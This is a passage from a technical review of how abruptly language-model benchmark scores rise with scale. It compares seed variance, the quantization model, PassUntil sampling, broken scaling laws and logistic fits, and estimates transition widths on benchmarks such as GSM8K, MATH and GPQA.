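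The same procedure produced no such pattern on three benchmarks where scores improve steadily with compute, which is some evidence against a pure artefact. But on those benchmarks, real differences in difficulty probably outweigh lucky guesses, so the comparison doesn't rule out a pure artefact.

The pattern also depends on how answers are scored. When Wu and Lo used accuracy, the hump on easy questions remained, but scores on the hardest groups fell to nearly zero and stayed there instead of tracing a clear U. When they used the probability the model assigned to the right answer, without rescaling the listed options' probabilities to sum to one, performance no longer worsened as compute increased on arithmetic or on question answering in Persian.

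Wu and Lo also used the trends for forecasting. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, then averaged the two. On MMLU this predicted the coming rise, while a sigmoid fitted to the same models' accuracy did not. However, they chose the shapes of the two curves to match the pattern they had already seen, and some more flexible curves forecast badly.

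### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Even for a single item, the curve may average over training runs with different outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition, using 200 random seeds at each size. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40, so the networks had to generalise to longer problems. One set of networks had six layers with 1 to 12 attention heads per layer, and another had 1 to 12 layers with eight heads per layer.

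At many sizes, the runs formed a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, but the mean rose more gradually. The share of runs above 20% accuracy also rose gradually, except for a jump between two and three layers. Highly successful runs first appeared at two heads per layer in the six-layer networks, and at three layers in the eight-head networks. By the usual estimate for transformers, networks of those two sizes have about 1.2 million and 9 million parameters, so parameter count alone doesn't determine where success becomes possible.

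All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues also scored each sum by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, and the runs still formed two groups.

The researchers found a similar pattern in larger models on MMLU. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on a mixture of 10% MMLU questions and 90% news text. Of 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, some scored near 0% and the others 25% or more. The low-scoring runs did worse than guessing because they had failed to learn the answer format. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. The experiment is a useful test of how random seeds affect results, but the runs shared most of their starting weights, so we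 can't use it to estimate how much full training runs would differ.

The format example also shows why the score on a benchmark with thousands of items can still jump. Under the variance rule, averaging smooths the curve when items have different thresholds. But a run that fails to learn the format fails on every item at once, so adding more items doesn't smooth the jump.

Developers usually train one model per size, which makes a gradual rise in the success rate look abrupt. Suppose 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs succeed at five sizes spaced evenly over one decade of model size, and that each run either fails or succeeds completely. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. The jump would appear at most 0.25 decades wide, the gap between neighbouring sizes, although the success rate takes a whole decade to rise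 from 10% to 90%. In most other cases the curve goes up and down.

Using the same seed at every size doesn't help, because the random starting weights of a small network aren't meaningfully related to those of a larger one. Zhao and colleagues used 250 seeds per size on a counting task, and could pick one seed whose curve jumped and another whose curve climbed almost in a straight line.

Averaging over seeds can also mislead. On the counting task, mean accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider, but the mean among successful runs rose throughout. Overall accuracy dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded. In a grammar task with 80 seeds per size, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy. Six-layer networks applied the rule they had learned more consistently. Most had learned the correct rule and scored 100%, but some had learned a simpler, wrong rule and scored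 0%.

### Abrupt skills and a smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, take averaging to its limit. They propose that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible skills, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They assume that the k-th quantum is useful on a share of the training text given by

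$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose each prediction depends on one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on that prediction from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta still has the higher loss wherever it needs a later one. Its average loss is therefore a plus (b − a) times the total frequency of the quanta after the n-th. Adding up those frequencies gives

$$L_n - a \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

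If every quantum takes up c parameters, a network with N parameters can learn about N/c quanta. Its loss then falls smoothly, as N to the power −α, although the curve is made up of abrupt steps.

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. They trained networks with 10 to 500 hidden neurons. As the networks grew, the average loss fell roughly as a power law, while the loss on each subtask stayed high up to some size and then dropped.

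Language models fit this account less well. In the Pythia family, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They add that the sharp drops could be noise, and that training models with several seeds at each size would help check this.

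Later work has kept the idea but questioned some of its predictions. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive how the benefit of larger models depends on the amount of data. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the idea accurately predicts how fast loss falls with parameter count, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

If the quantization model is literally correct, reading A is true for skills and false for most benchmarks. The network learns the k-th quantum as it grows from (k − 1)c to kc parameters, a range of about 0.43/k decades, so later quanta have narrower transitions. A benchmark that depends equally on quanta 1,000 to 10,000 goes from a score of 10% to 90% as the network learns quanta 1,900 to 9,100, which spans 0.68 decades. The transition is just as wide for a harder benchmark that depends equally on quanta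 10,000 to 100,000, although each of its skills has a transition about ten times narrower. For a benchmark that depends only on quanta 1,000 to 1,100, the transition spans 0.03 decades. Michaud and colleagues accordingly attribute high breakthroughness to tasks that need a single quantum or several close together in the sequence.

### The data needed to separate the widths

Measuring the width of individual transitions requires separate results for each question, training run and repeated answer, across closely spaced sizes of one model family. Repeated answers are needed because a 50% average success rate on a question can mean that every run gets it right half the time, or that half the runs always get it right. With only one answer per run, these cases look the same.

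| Source of variation | Data that separate it | Existing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Results for each question at each size | 37,682 questions and 14 model sizes (Truong and colleagues) |
| Repeated answers | Many answers to each question from each model | 100 answers (Xu and colleagues), up to 2,500 (Truong and colleagues) |
| Seeds | Many training runs at each size | 200 runs on addition, 250 on counting (Zhao and colleagues) |
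| Model families | One training recipe at many sizes | Pythia |

The number of training runs needed depends on how wide the transitions are. If each item's transition is 0.3 decades wide, model sizes about 0.1 decades apart would put roughly three sizes inside each one. If τ is 0.7, about 95% of the thresholds lie within a range of 2.8 decades, so covering them takes about 30 sizes. With 20 seeds at each size, that is 600 training runs, and a success rate near 50% would still have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues did more runs than this for addition alone, but they used tiny networks. Here the largest model would have to be several hundred times the size of the smallest. Training fewer sizes would save money but add fitting error.

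Item-level fits like those of Truong and colleagues offer an easier test of reading A. In their data, ability rose roughly linearly with log compute, so if reading A is right, harder questions, with larger z_j, should also have larger d_j. But their curves have no floor for guessing, which distorts the slopes on multiple-choice questions. Also, without repeated runs at each size, d_j can't distinguish a gradual improvement in every run from a gradual rise in the share of runs that succeed.

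## Can a width be fitted from a handful of model sizes?

A handful of sizes often gives only an upper limit on the width. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters gets 0 of 100 questions right, one with 100 billion gets 90 right, and success follows a logistic curve with a chance level of 0 and a ceiling of 100%. If the smaller model's true success rate is p, the probability that it gets all 100 questions wrong is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 3%. At 95% confidence, its true rate could therefore be anything from 0 to about 3%.

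The two models are one decade apart, so the slope per decade is the difference between their log-odds:

$$k = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At p = 3% this gives 2.20 + 3.48 = 5.67, so the width is 4.39/5.67, or 0.77 decades. If p is one in a billion, the width is 0.19 decades, and it approaches zero as p does. All of these curves are consistent with a score of 0 of 100, so the data put an upper limit of about 0.8 decades on the width of the transition but no lower limit.

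Asking the smaller model more questions tightens the limit slowly.

| Questions, all answered wrongly | Highest plausible success rate | Greatest width |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.77 decades |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.55 decades |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.43 decades |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.35 decades |

The larger model's score is also uncertain. If its true rate is 82% instead of 90%, the first limit rises to 0.88 decades. A four-option test is even less informative, because a model that gets 25 of 100 questions right could have a true score as high as 33%, which is 11% of the way from chance to ceiling. The limit then becomes about one decade.

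A third model halfway between them on the log axis, at 32 billion parameters, would help more. If it also scores 0 of 100, the upper limit on the width halves to 0.39 decades, but there is still no lower limit. If it gets 30 right, the two larger models give a width of 0.72 decades, and sampling error in the 30 alone allows roughly 0.6 to 0.8. This is an estimate rather than an upper limit, because two scores now lie between floor and ceiling. A floor score followed by a high one only shows that most of the rise happens between those two model sizes. Several of the 2022 emergence plots show this pattern.

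### Threshold, slope and ceiling

The width and the threshold are also hard to separate. In the two-model example, the curve must pass through 90% at 100 billion parameters, so the threshold is half a width below that. A width of 0.77 decades puts the threshold at 41 billion parameters, and a width of 0.1 decades puts it at 89 billion.

An unknown ceiling adds another trade-off. Suppose the scores are 10% at 10 billion parameters and 30% at 32 billion, measured without error. Three different curves pass exactly through both points:

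| Assumed ceiling | Width | Threshold | Predicted score at 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 decades | 65 billion | 62% |
| 60% | 1.4 decades | 32 billion | 50% |
| 40% | 1.0 decades | 18 billion | 39% |

No number of extra questions at the two tested sizes would help here. A larger model would.

Scores from far below the threshold have a further weakness. With a chance level of zero, the bottom of the logistic curve is approximately an exponential in x, the logarithm of size:

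$$\ln S \approx (\ln A - k\,x_0) + k\,x$$

The ceiling A and the threshold x₀ appear only inside the bracket, so a higher ceiling with a later threshold fits just as well. The slope k appears separately, so in principle we can estimate the width from the tail of the curve, before models get near the threshold. But scores in the tail are so small that ordinary tests can't measure how fast they grow.

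To put numbers on this, treat the questions as independent and give n of them to each of two models that are Δ decades apart. If their true success rates are f₁ and f₂, the standard error of the slope is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n f_1(1-f_1)} + \frac{1}{n f_2(1-f_2)}}$$

This table covers a transition one decade (a factor of ten) wide and two models one decade apart in size. In each row, both models are ten times smaller than in the row above.

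| True success rates | Questions per model for an 11% standard error |
|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 100 |
| 0.14% and 10% | 3,300 |
| 0.0017% and 0.14% | 270,000 |

With only 100 questions, the smaller model in the second row would score zero 87% of the time, so data from below the threshold barely constrain the slope. A researcher without the required hundreds of thousands of questions can get the same effect by letting the model answer each question many times.

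### Sampling until a success appears

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method for estimating very low success rates. The model generates random answers, and a program checks each one until r answers have passed. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu, Liu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped at 100,000 attempts, so the method could detect success rates around one in 100,000. For programming problems, they stopped at 10,000 attempts.

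The maximum-likelihood estimate r/K, the rate that makes the observed count most probable, is too high on average. When the true rate is 0.1%, 1/K averages about 0.7% and 2/K about 0.2%. With r = 1, the overestimate is proportionally larger at lower rates, which would flatten the tail and make a transition look wider. This bias may not have affected all the published figures, because the scores the paper prints for two programming problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests a fixed number of attempts.

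Hu, Liu and colleagues trained two series of language models, each with seven sizes from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and predicted the largest model's performance from the other six. They fitted the all-or-nothing formula, in which the success rate is exp(−cN^−α), to the average score and, separately, to each question. For questions that the small models almost never got right, they filled in the missing rates using the loss on the correct answer. The tasks here are HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two tasks from BIG-bench.

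| Task (model series) | Actual score | One curve for the average | One curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (2) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract cites the first HumanEval prediction, which was off by 0.05% of the actual value. That was the best of four predictions, and the same procedure missed by 19% on Emoji Movie. The largest model is also only 0.2 decades above the next one. More importantly for width, no score in the table is above 7%. The experiment showed that progress in the tail can be regular enough to extrapolate over a short distance, but it didn't show where the rise ends.

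The formula did worse on eight other BIG-bench tasks, which ask a model to follow odd patterns such as reversing a list of letters. Five of the eight curves bent when plotted on axes where the formula gives a straight line, with the exponent α rising as models grew. A rising α narrows the transition, so a width extrapolated from the early part of such a curve would be too large. The other three tasks were so hard that the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

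Hu, Liu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. They prove that a chain of reasoning steps can't cause it if each step follows the formula, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits the whole chain. They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits for the same task and that a faster-improving one takes over. A mixture of two circuits fit the curves better, but it has twice as many adjustable constants. Each task had only 20 questions, and they describe the test as loose.

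PassUntil requires tasks with a chance level of zero, because lucky guesses would otherwise obscure the tiny success rates it measures. Even in Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a row of emojis, Hu, Liu and colleagues had to drop films whose titles were common words like "it", because models of every size produced those by accident.

### What followed PassUntil

Later papers describe ways to learn about rare successes with less computation. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses between one and 100 attempts per problem to predict how many problems a model solves in up to 1,000 attempts each, and checks the predictions against 10,000 attempts per problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the most extreme cases in a test sample to estimate how often a model will do something it never did in that sample.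 Both methods hold the model fixed, so neither gives a curve over model size. Berti and colleagues describe another approach, which predicts performance on a hard task from the same models' results on easier, correlated tasks.

In the most direct successor, *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make the hard task itself easier by putting part of a worked solution in the prompt, for instance with a certain share of its words masked. They tested GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, the models scored near zero up to 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%.

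They then fitted all the scores together. Leaving out a floor and a ceiling, their formula is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}$$

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help and the β are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test. A version in which a stronger model nudges the choice of words, fitted to models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted the accuracy of the 10²³ model (25.9%) to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary fit to the same models came out 13 points too low. When the fit used only the three smallest models, the ordinary forecast was too high instead.

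The formula assumes that the slope β₁ is the same however much help the model gets. It takes the width from easy versions of the test, where small models have measurable scores, and applies it to the hard version, where they don't. If reading A held for these versions, that width would be too large. van Adrichem and colleagues found that the lines joining equal scores ran roughly parallel in a plot of compute against help, which suggests that the width did not change much with difficulty, though they note that this fits some model families better than others. This is only a partial test of reading A, because a problem with hints is not the same as an easier problem.

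### A formula with a bend in it

All of these forecasts assume that the trend continues in the same form. The broken neural scaling law drops that assumption. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws end to end with smooth bends between them. With one bend, or break, the error y at size x is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

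Here a is the error that remains at any size, and b sets the overall scale. The reducible error falls as x to the power −c₀ well below d, where the large bracket is close to 1, and as x to the power −(c₀ + c₁) well above d. The break between the two exponents is at d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. The change of exponent goes from 10% to 90% complete over 1.9f decades of x.

If c₀ is 0 and c₁ is 1/f, the formula reduces to the logistic curve, with threshold d and width 1.9f decades. In general, the width depends on c₁ as well as f. Suppose the error is flat before the break, the break is sharp (f close to 0) and the error eventually falls to zero. The error then follows the second power law down, and takes 0.95/c₁ decades to go from 10% to 90% of the way, which is nearly a whole decade if c₁ = 1. A narrow transition needs both a small f and a large c₁, which is how Caballero and colleagues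 describe the most extreme cases.

In the comparison by Caballero and colleagues, the formula extrapolated best on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while none of four older formulas was best on more than 14%. But it needs six constants to fit one break and three more for each further break, and even GPT-3 came in only eight sizes. They suggest choosing the number of breaks by holding back the largest few points as a check, which leaves the sizes that matter most out of the fit.

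They also tested how early a fit can detect a break, using a small transformer that learned four-digit addition and varying the number of training examples rather than parameters. The break came at about 415 examples. Although each point averaged more than 1,000 seeds, the extrapolation worked only when the fit included points with at least 720 examples, well past the break. In a simulation without noise, it still needed points up to 415.

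With f = 0.1 and c₁ = 5 in the formula, (x/d)^(1/f) at half the break position is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the break changes the reducible error there by 0.05%. With f = 1 and the same c₁, the change would be 87%. A sharp break is therefore almost undetectable in earlier points, however carefully someone measures them. Caballero and colleagues conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

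### Is the logistic curve the right shape?

The choice of formula matters most when the data stop early. The two programming problems with scores in multiples of 1/1,600 make a good test. On the easy one, success rates rose from 0.4% at the smallest of six sizes to 80% at 1.5 billion parameters. On the hard one, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three scored 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81%. Fitting a straight line to the transformed scores, with a ceiling of 100%, gives these results:

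| Problem | Formula | Threshold | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Logistic | 0.6 billion | 1.1 decades |
| Easy | All-or-nothing | 0.6 billion | 1.7 decades |
| Hard | Logistic | 13 billion | 0.8 decades |
| Hard | All-or-nothing | 275 billion | 3.5 decades |

On the easy problem, the two formulas agree on the threshold and differ moderately on the width. On the hard problem, their thresholds differ by a factor of 20 and their widths by a factor of more than 4. The choice of formula also reverses the conclusion about reading A, because the harder problem has the narrower transition under the logistic fit but the wider one under the all-or-nothing fit. If the hard problem got 1,600 attempts at each size, its lowest non-zero score comes from a single success, so neither fit to that problem is very reliable. But even with better data from the same three sizes, the two formulas would still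 give very different results.

Broader comparisons suggest that no simple formula works everywhere. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results on how task scores vary with training loss. After the usual transformation, a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend.

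Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replace the formula with a small neural network. They trained it on the histories of 144 training runs, covering six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 training datasets, with scores on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model assigned to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, and predicts the remaining scores. Its mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves.

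Hu, Pan and colleagues gave the logistic curves an advantage by supplying the true future loss of each model. But they fitted only one curve per task to all the training runs together, whereas the network could adjust to each run. In one example, the logistic curve predicted too high a score for a model with 150 million parameters and too low a score for one with 1 billion, as one would expect if different models follow shifted curves. The network kept about 90% of the improvement when it was given only the earlier scores, without token probabilities.

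The result is a good reason not to use one logistic curve for every model, but it is weaker evidence about whether any single model family follows an S-curve in log N. The horizontal axis was loss during training, not model size, and many of the scores moved very little. On SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, always guessing the average score gave an error of 2.4 points, so the data can't have covered much of an S-curve there. The broken scaling law also didn't clearly improve on the logistic. It had the lower error on four of the ten tasks or groups of tasks that the paper lists separately.

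### The least an experiment needs

A logistic curve has four unknowns: chance level, ceiling, threshold and slope. It could fit results from four model sizes exactly, so at least five are needed to test the fit. One model should be clearly below the transition and one clearly above it, to measure the chance level and ceiling. By the formula for the standard error above, the two most useful sizes for estimating the slope are at about 8% and 92% of the rise.

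The fifth size belongs in the middle, where it tests the curve's shape. A logistic and an all-or-nothing curve that agree at 10% and 90% predict 50% and 61%, respectively, halfway between those points on the log axis. With 100 questions, a score near the middle has a standard error of 5 points, which is too large to distinguish the curves reliably, while 400 questions reduce it to 2.5. For a transition one decade wide, the five sizes would span about two decades. Nobody knows the threshold beforehand, so in practice the experiment needs more than five sizes, all from one family with one training recipe.

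Adding test questions doesn't reduce the error caused by differences between training runs. Suppose a model's threshold varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1 decades. With one run at each of two sizes a decade apart, this adds an error of 14% to the fitted width. Averaging over several runs at each size would reduce that error.

A fitted width also needs an error range. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), most methods for fitting scaling laws give a single best curve without one. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) is an exception, using the bootstrap to refit the curve to many resampled copies of the data and carry the uncertainty through to its predictions. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) found that its confidence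 intervals narrowed as the fit included more points. However, resampling questions fails when a model gets every question wrong. Every resample of 100 wrong answers contains 100 wrong answers, so the bootstrap gives a score of zero no error range, even though the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 3%. A width based on such scores should come with an upper limit only.

Testing reading A requires fitting a width for each of at least two tasks with different thresholds. Distinguishing a width of 1.0 decades from one of 0.8 requires a standard error of about 8% on each estimate. If random seeds shift the threshold by 0.1 decades, 400 questions and six training runs at each size would be just enough.

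## How wide are the transitions on real benchmarks?

Most published S-curve fits imply that training compute must increase by a factor of between 100 and 100,000 for a benchmark score to go from 10% to 90% of the way up the curve. The narrowest transition, for three-digit subtraction, takes less than a factor of 10. Tasks with larger thresholds don't have narrower transitions in these fits, although the data are too weak to rule out a mild trend.

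### Early extrapolations

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2023) collects three rounds of forecasts, made in 2020, 2022 and 2023. The first round fitted S-curves to the GPT-3 models' benchmark scores, and the later rounds added PaLM, then PaLM-2 and GPT-4. Each curve runs from chance level to a guess at the highest possible score. The horizontal axis is the model's estimated loss, relabelled with the compute an efficiently trained model would need to reach that loss.

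GPT-4's average score was close to the forecast, but OpenAI had published comparable scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 did better than forecast on ARC (school science questions), worse on WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and DROP (reading with arithmetic), and as forecast on HellaSwag (everyday events). These results are a weak test of a curve's slope because there are so few benchmarks and they are near their ceilings.

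The width of a transition also depends on how losses are converted to compute. Two reasonable conversions for the GPT-3 models differed by a factor of about 4 for the smallest model and 1.6 for the largest. Because these factors differ, the choice of conversion changes the distance between the two models on the compute axis, and therefore the width of any transition fitted to them.

A larger study by the research organisation Epoch AI, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. It also converts each model's size and training data into an estimated loss, then fits an S-curve to the scores. To test the curves, Epoch AI hid the best models' scores and predicted them from the other models' scores.

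For BIG-bench and MMLU as a whole, predictions one order of magnitude ahead in scale were off by 6 percentage points on average. Individual BIG-bench tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. We would expect this pattern if a whole benchmark averages over tasks with different thresholds. The study also found that results from low-scoring models alone are of little use for predicting performance far ahead, for the same reasons that a slope is hard to fit from the tail of a curve.

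### Fits from about 100 models

Ruan published the fitted formulas, so the widths can be calculated. The method first uses principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks to three numbers, each a weighted combination of the scores. Together they account for about 97% of the variation between models. A logistic curve then relates these three numbers to the score on a new task.

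To put the result on a familiar axis, Ruan converts each model's three numbers into Llama-2-equivalent compute, the compute that a model from Meta's Llama-2 family would need to do equally well on the task. For word unscrambling, the fitted curve is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2.00\,x - 6.11)}}$$

where x is the base-10 logarithm of Llama-2-equivalent compute, in units of 10²¹ FLOP. The threshold is at x = 6.11/2.00 = 3.06, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The width is 4.39/2.00 = 2.2 decades.

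The table gives the same calculation for eight tasks, four of which come from the 2022 list of emergent abilities. The last column comes from separate fits to the models' actual training compute.

| Task | Threshold (Llama-2-equivalent FLOP) | Width in Llama-2-equivalent compute | Width in actual compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 4.2 × 10²² | 0.8 decades | 1.8 decades |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2.0 | 3.8 |
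| GSM8K (school maths), with written reasoning | 5.1 × 10²³ | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Word unscrambling | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| BBH (difficult BIG-bench tasks) | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| Questions in Persian | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The widths in the last column depend on correcting an axis label. The plots label actual compute as log₁₀ in units of 10²¹ FLOP, but the axis runs to about 10, which would mean 10³¹ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models plotted, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the natural logarithm of that figure in the same units is 10.5. The slopes must therefore be per unit of natural logarithm, so each width is 1.9 divided by the slope. Using 4.4 instead of 1.9, as the label implies, would make these transitions 2.3 times too wide.

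Widths in Llama-2-equivalent compute are also widths in parameters, at least for a hypothetical extended Llama-2 family. Meta trained the 7-billion and 70-billion versions on the same amount of text, 2 trillion tokens, so compute within the family is proportional to size. For a typical task in the table, the transition would span about two decades of parameters, for example from 7 billion to 700 billion. If training data grew in proportion to size and the extra compute were just as useful, the transition would span about one decade.

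Either way, tasks that looked abrupt in 2022 have transitions one or two orders of magnitude wide when many models fill the gaps. Ruan tested the curves mainly by using them to predict scores. For the four emergent tasks, Ruan fitted the curves only to weaker models, and the typical errors in predicting stronger ones were 6 to 11 percentage points. With actual compute on the horizontal axis, the errors were 11 to 35 points.

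The exact widths are less certain than the general picture. For three-digit subtraction, the width is 5.0 decades with one principal component, 4.7 with two, 0.8 with three and 1.2 with four. The fits with one or two components predicted the stronger models' performance very badly, so the narrow estimates are more believable. For questions in Persian, the width stays between 1.9 and 2.4 decades however many components are used.

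The widths also depend on the choice of Llama-2 as the reference family. The first principal component, a kind of general ability, rises by 0.52 for each tenfold increase in compute in Llama-2 but by 0.13 in OPT, an earlier Meta family. If a task depended on that component alone, its transition would span four times as many orders of magnitude of compute in OPT as in Llama-2. OPT's training may have used compute less efficiently, or its models may have been too weak for the benchmarks to register much progress.

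Prompting can change the slope of the transition as well as its threshold. When models had to answer GSM8K problems directly, without writing out their reasoning, the fitted threshold was 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the width was 4.0 decades. With written reasoning, the threshold fell by a factor of almost 50 and the width fell to 2.2 decades. The forecasts of van Adrichem and colleagues, however, assume that help in the prompt does not change the slope.

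### From a reported gain to a width

Some sources report a gain per tenfold increase in compute instead of a fitted curve. Epoch AI plotted models released up to late 2024 on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA with four options per question. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP scored near chance or worse, some because they didn't follow the answer format. Above that, scores rose by about 12 points with each tenfold increase. On MATH Level 5, the corresponding gain is about 17 points.

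On GPQA Diamond, the rise from 25% to 100% is 75 points, and the middle 80% of it is 60 points. If the gain were constant, those 60 points would take

$$w = \frac{0.8 \times 75}{12} = 5.0 \text{ decades of compute}$$

MATH Level 5 questions aren't multiple choice, so the middle 80% of the rise runs from 10% to 90% accuracy, a gain of 80 points. At 17 points per decade, that gain would take 4.7 decades.

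A constant gain is a poor description of an S-curve, so the answer depends on where Epoch AI measured it. The slope of a logistic curve at a given point is

$$\frac{dS}{dx} = (A - c)\,k\,f(1-f)$$

where f is again the share of the rise completed. If the gain of 12 points applies at a score of 40%, f is 0.2, which makes k equal to 1.0 and the width 4.4 decades. If it applies halfway up, where the curve is steepest, k is 0.64 and the width is 6.9 decades. The listed models with known compute above 10²⁴ FLOP scored between 29% and 51%, so the lower figure is probably closer. It is still well above the 2.4 decades that Ruan's fit gives for GPQA in Llama-2-equivalent compute, and somewhat above the 3.5 in actual compute.

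### What pooling does to the slope

These conversions treat all the models as one family, which they aren't. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scored 42% with about a twentieth of the compute. Such differences make the transition wider for the pooled models than for any one family.

Training methods can matter as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI lists the same compute for Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, and Llama 3.1 70B, released three months later. The first scored 22% on MATH Level 5 and the second 39%. That 17-point gain is as large as the one attributed to a tenfold increase.

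Release dates can also distort the slope in the opposite direction, because the largest models are often the newest and best trained. Ho and colleagues measured this on their capability scale. Capability rose by an average of 0.168 per unit of the natural logarithm of compute within the three Llama families they analysed, and by 0.22 when they pooled all models with known compute. Using the pooled figure would make every transition look 24% narrower.

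The same figures let us convert the capability scale into compute. A gain of 0.168 per natural-log unit is 0.39 per decade, so a benchmark with slope α is 4.39/(0.39α), or about 11.4/α, decades wide. WinoGrande, whose slope Ho and colleagues fix at 1, is therefore about 11.4 decades wide. A benchmark would need a slope of 5.7 to be two decades wide.

WinoGrande's transition is very wide partly because of guessing. Each question has two options, so random answers score 50%, but the fitted curve runs from 0% to 100%. If the rise is measured from 50% instead, its 10% and 90% points are scores of 55% and 95%. The fitted curve reaches these scores at capabilities of 0.20 and 2.94, which are 7.1 decades apart. That is still very wide, and it has a large error because the estimated gain in capability varies between model families, from 0.12 for Llama 3.1 to 0.20 for Llama 2.

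### The best models at each level of compute

Fitting a curve to the best models' scores instead of the average can reduce the effect of mixed training methods. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve for each of six benchmarks to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. They used about 5,000 existing models and 2,400 newly tested ones, most of which were base models that had been trained further to follow instructions or solve problems.

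The curve uses a percentile rather than the maximum because one odd model can set the maximum. For example, a model with about 1 billion parameters scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. If models with equal compute differ only in how efficiently they use it, the percentile curve is the ordinary curve shifted to the left, without the extra width that comes from averaging over efficient and inefficient models.

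An S-shaped logistic curve was about as accurate on later models as a more flexible rising curve. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. The share of models below the logistic curve differed from the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

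At 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted boundary on MATH Level 5 is 54%, while Ruan's fit to actual compute, which describes typical base models, gives 14%. Ruan's fit reaches its 50% threshold at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the boundary passes 50% below 10²⁴. Further training and newer methods have therefore lowered the threshold by at least a factor of ten.

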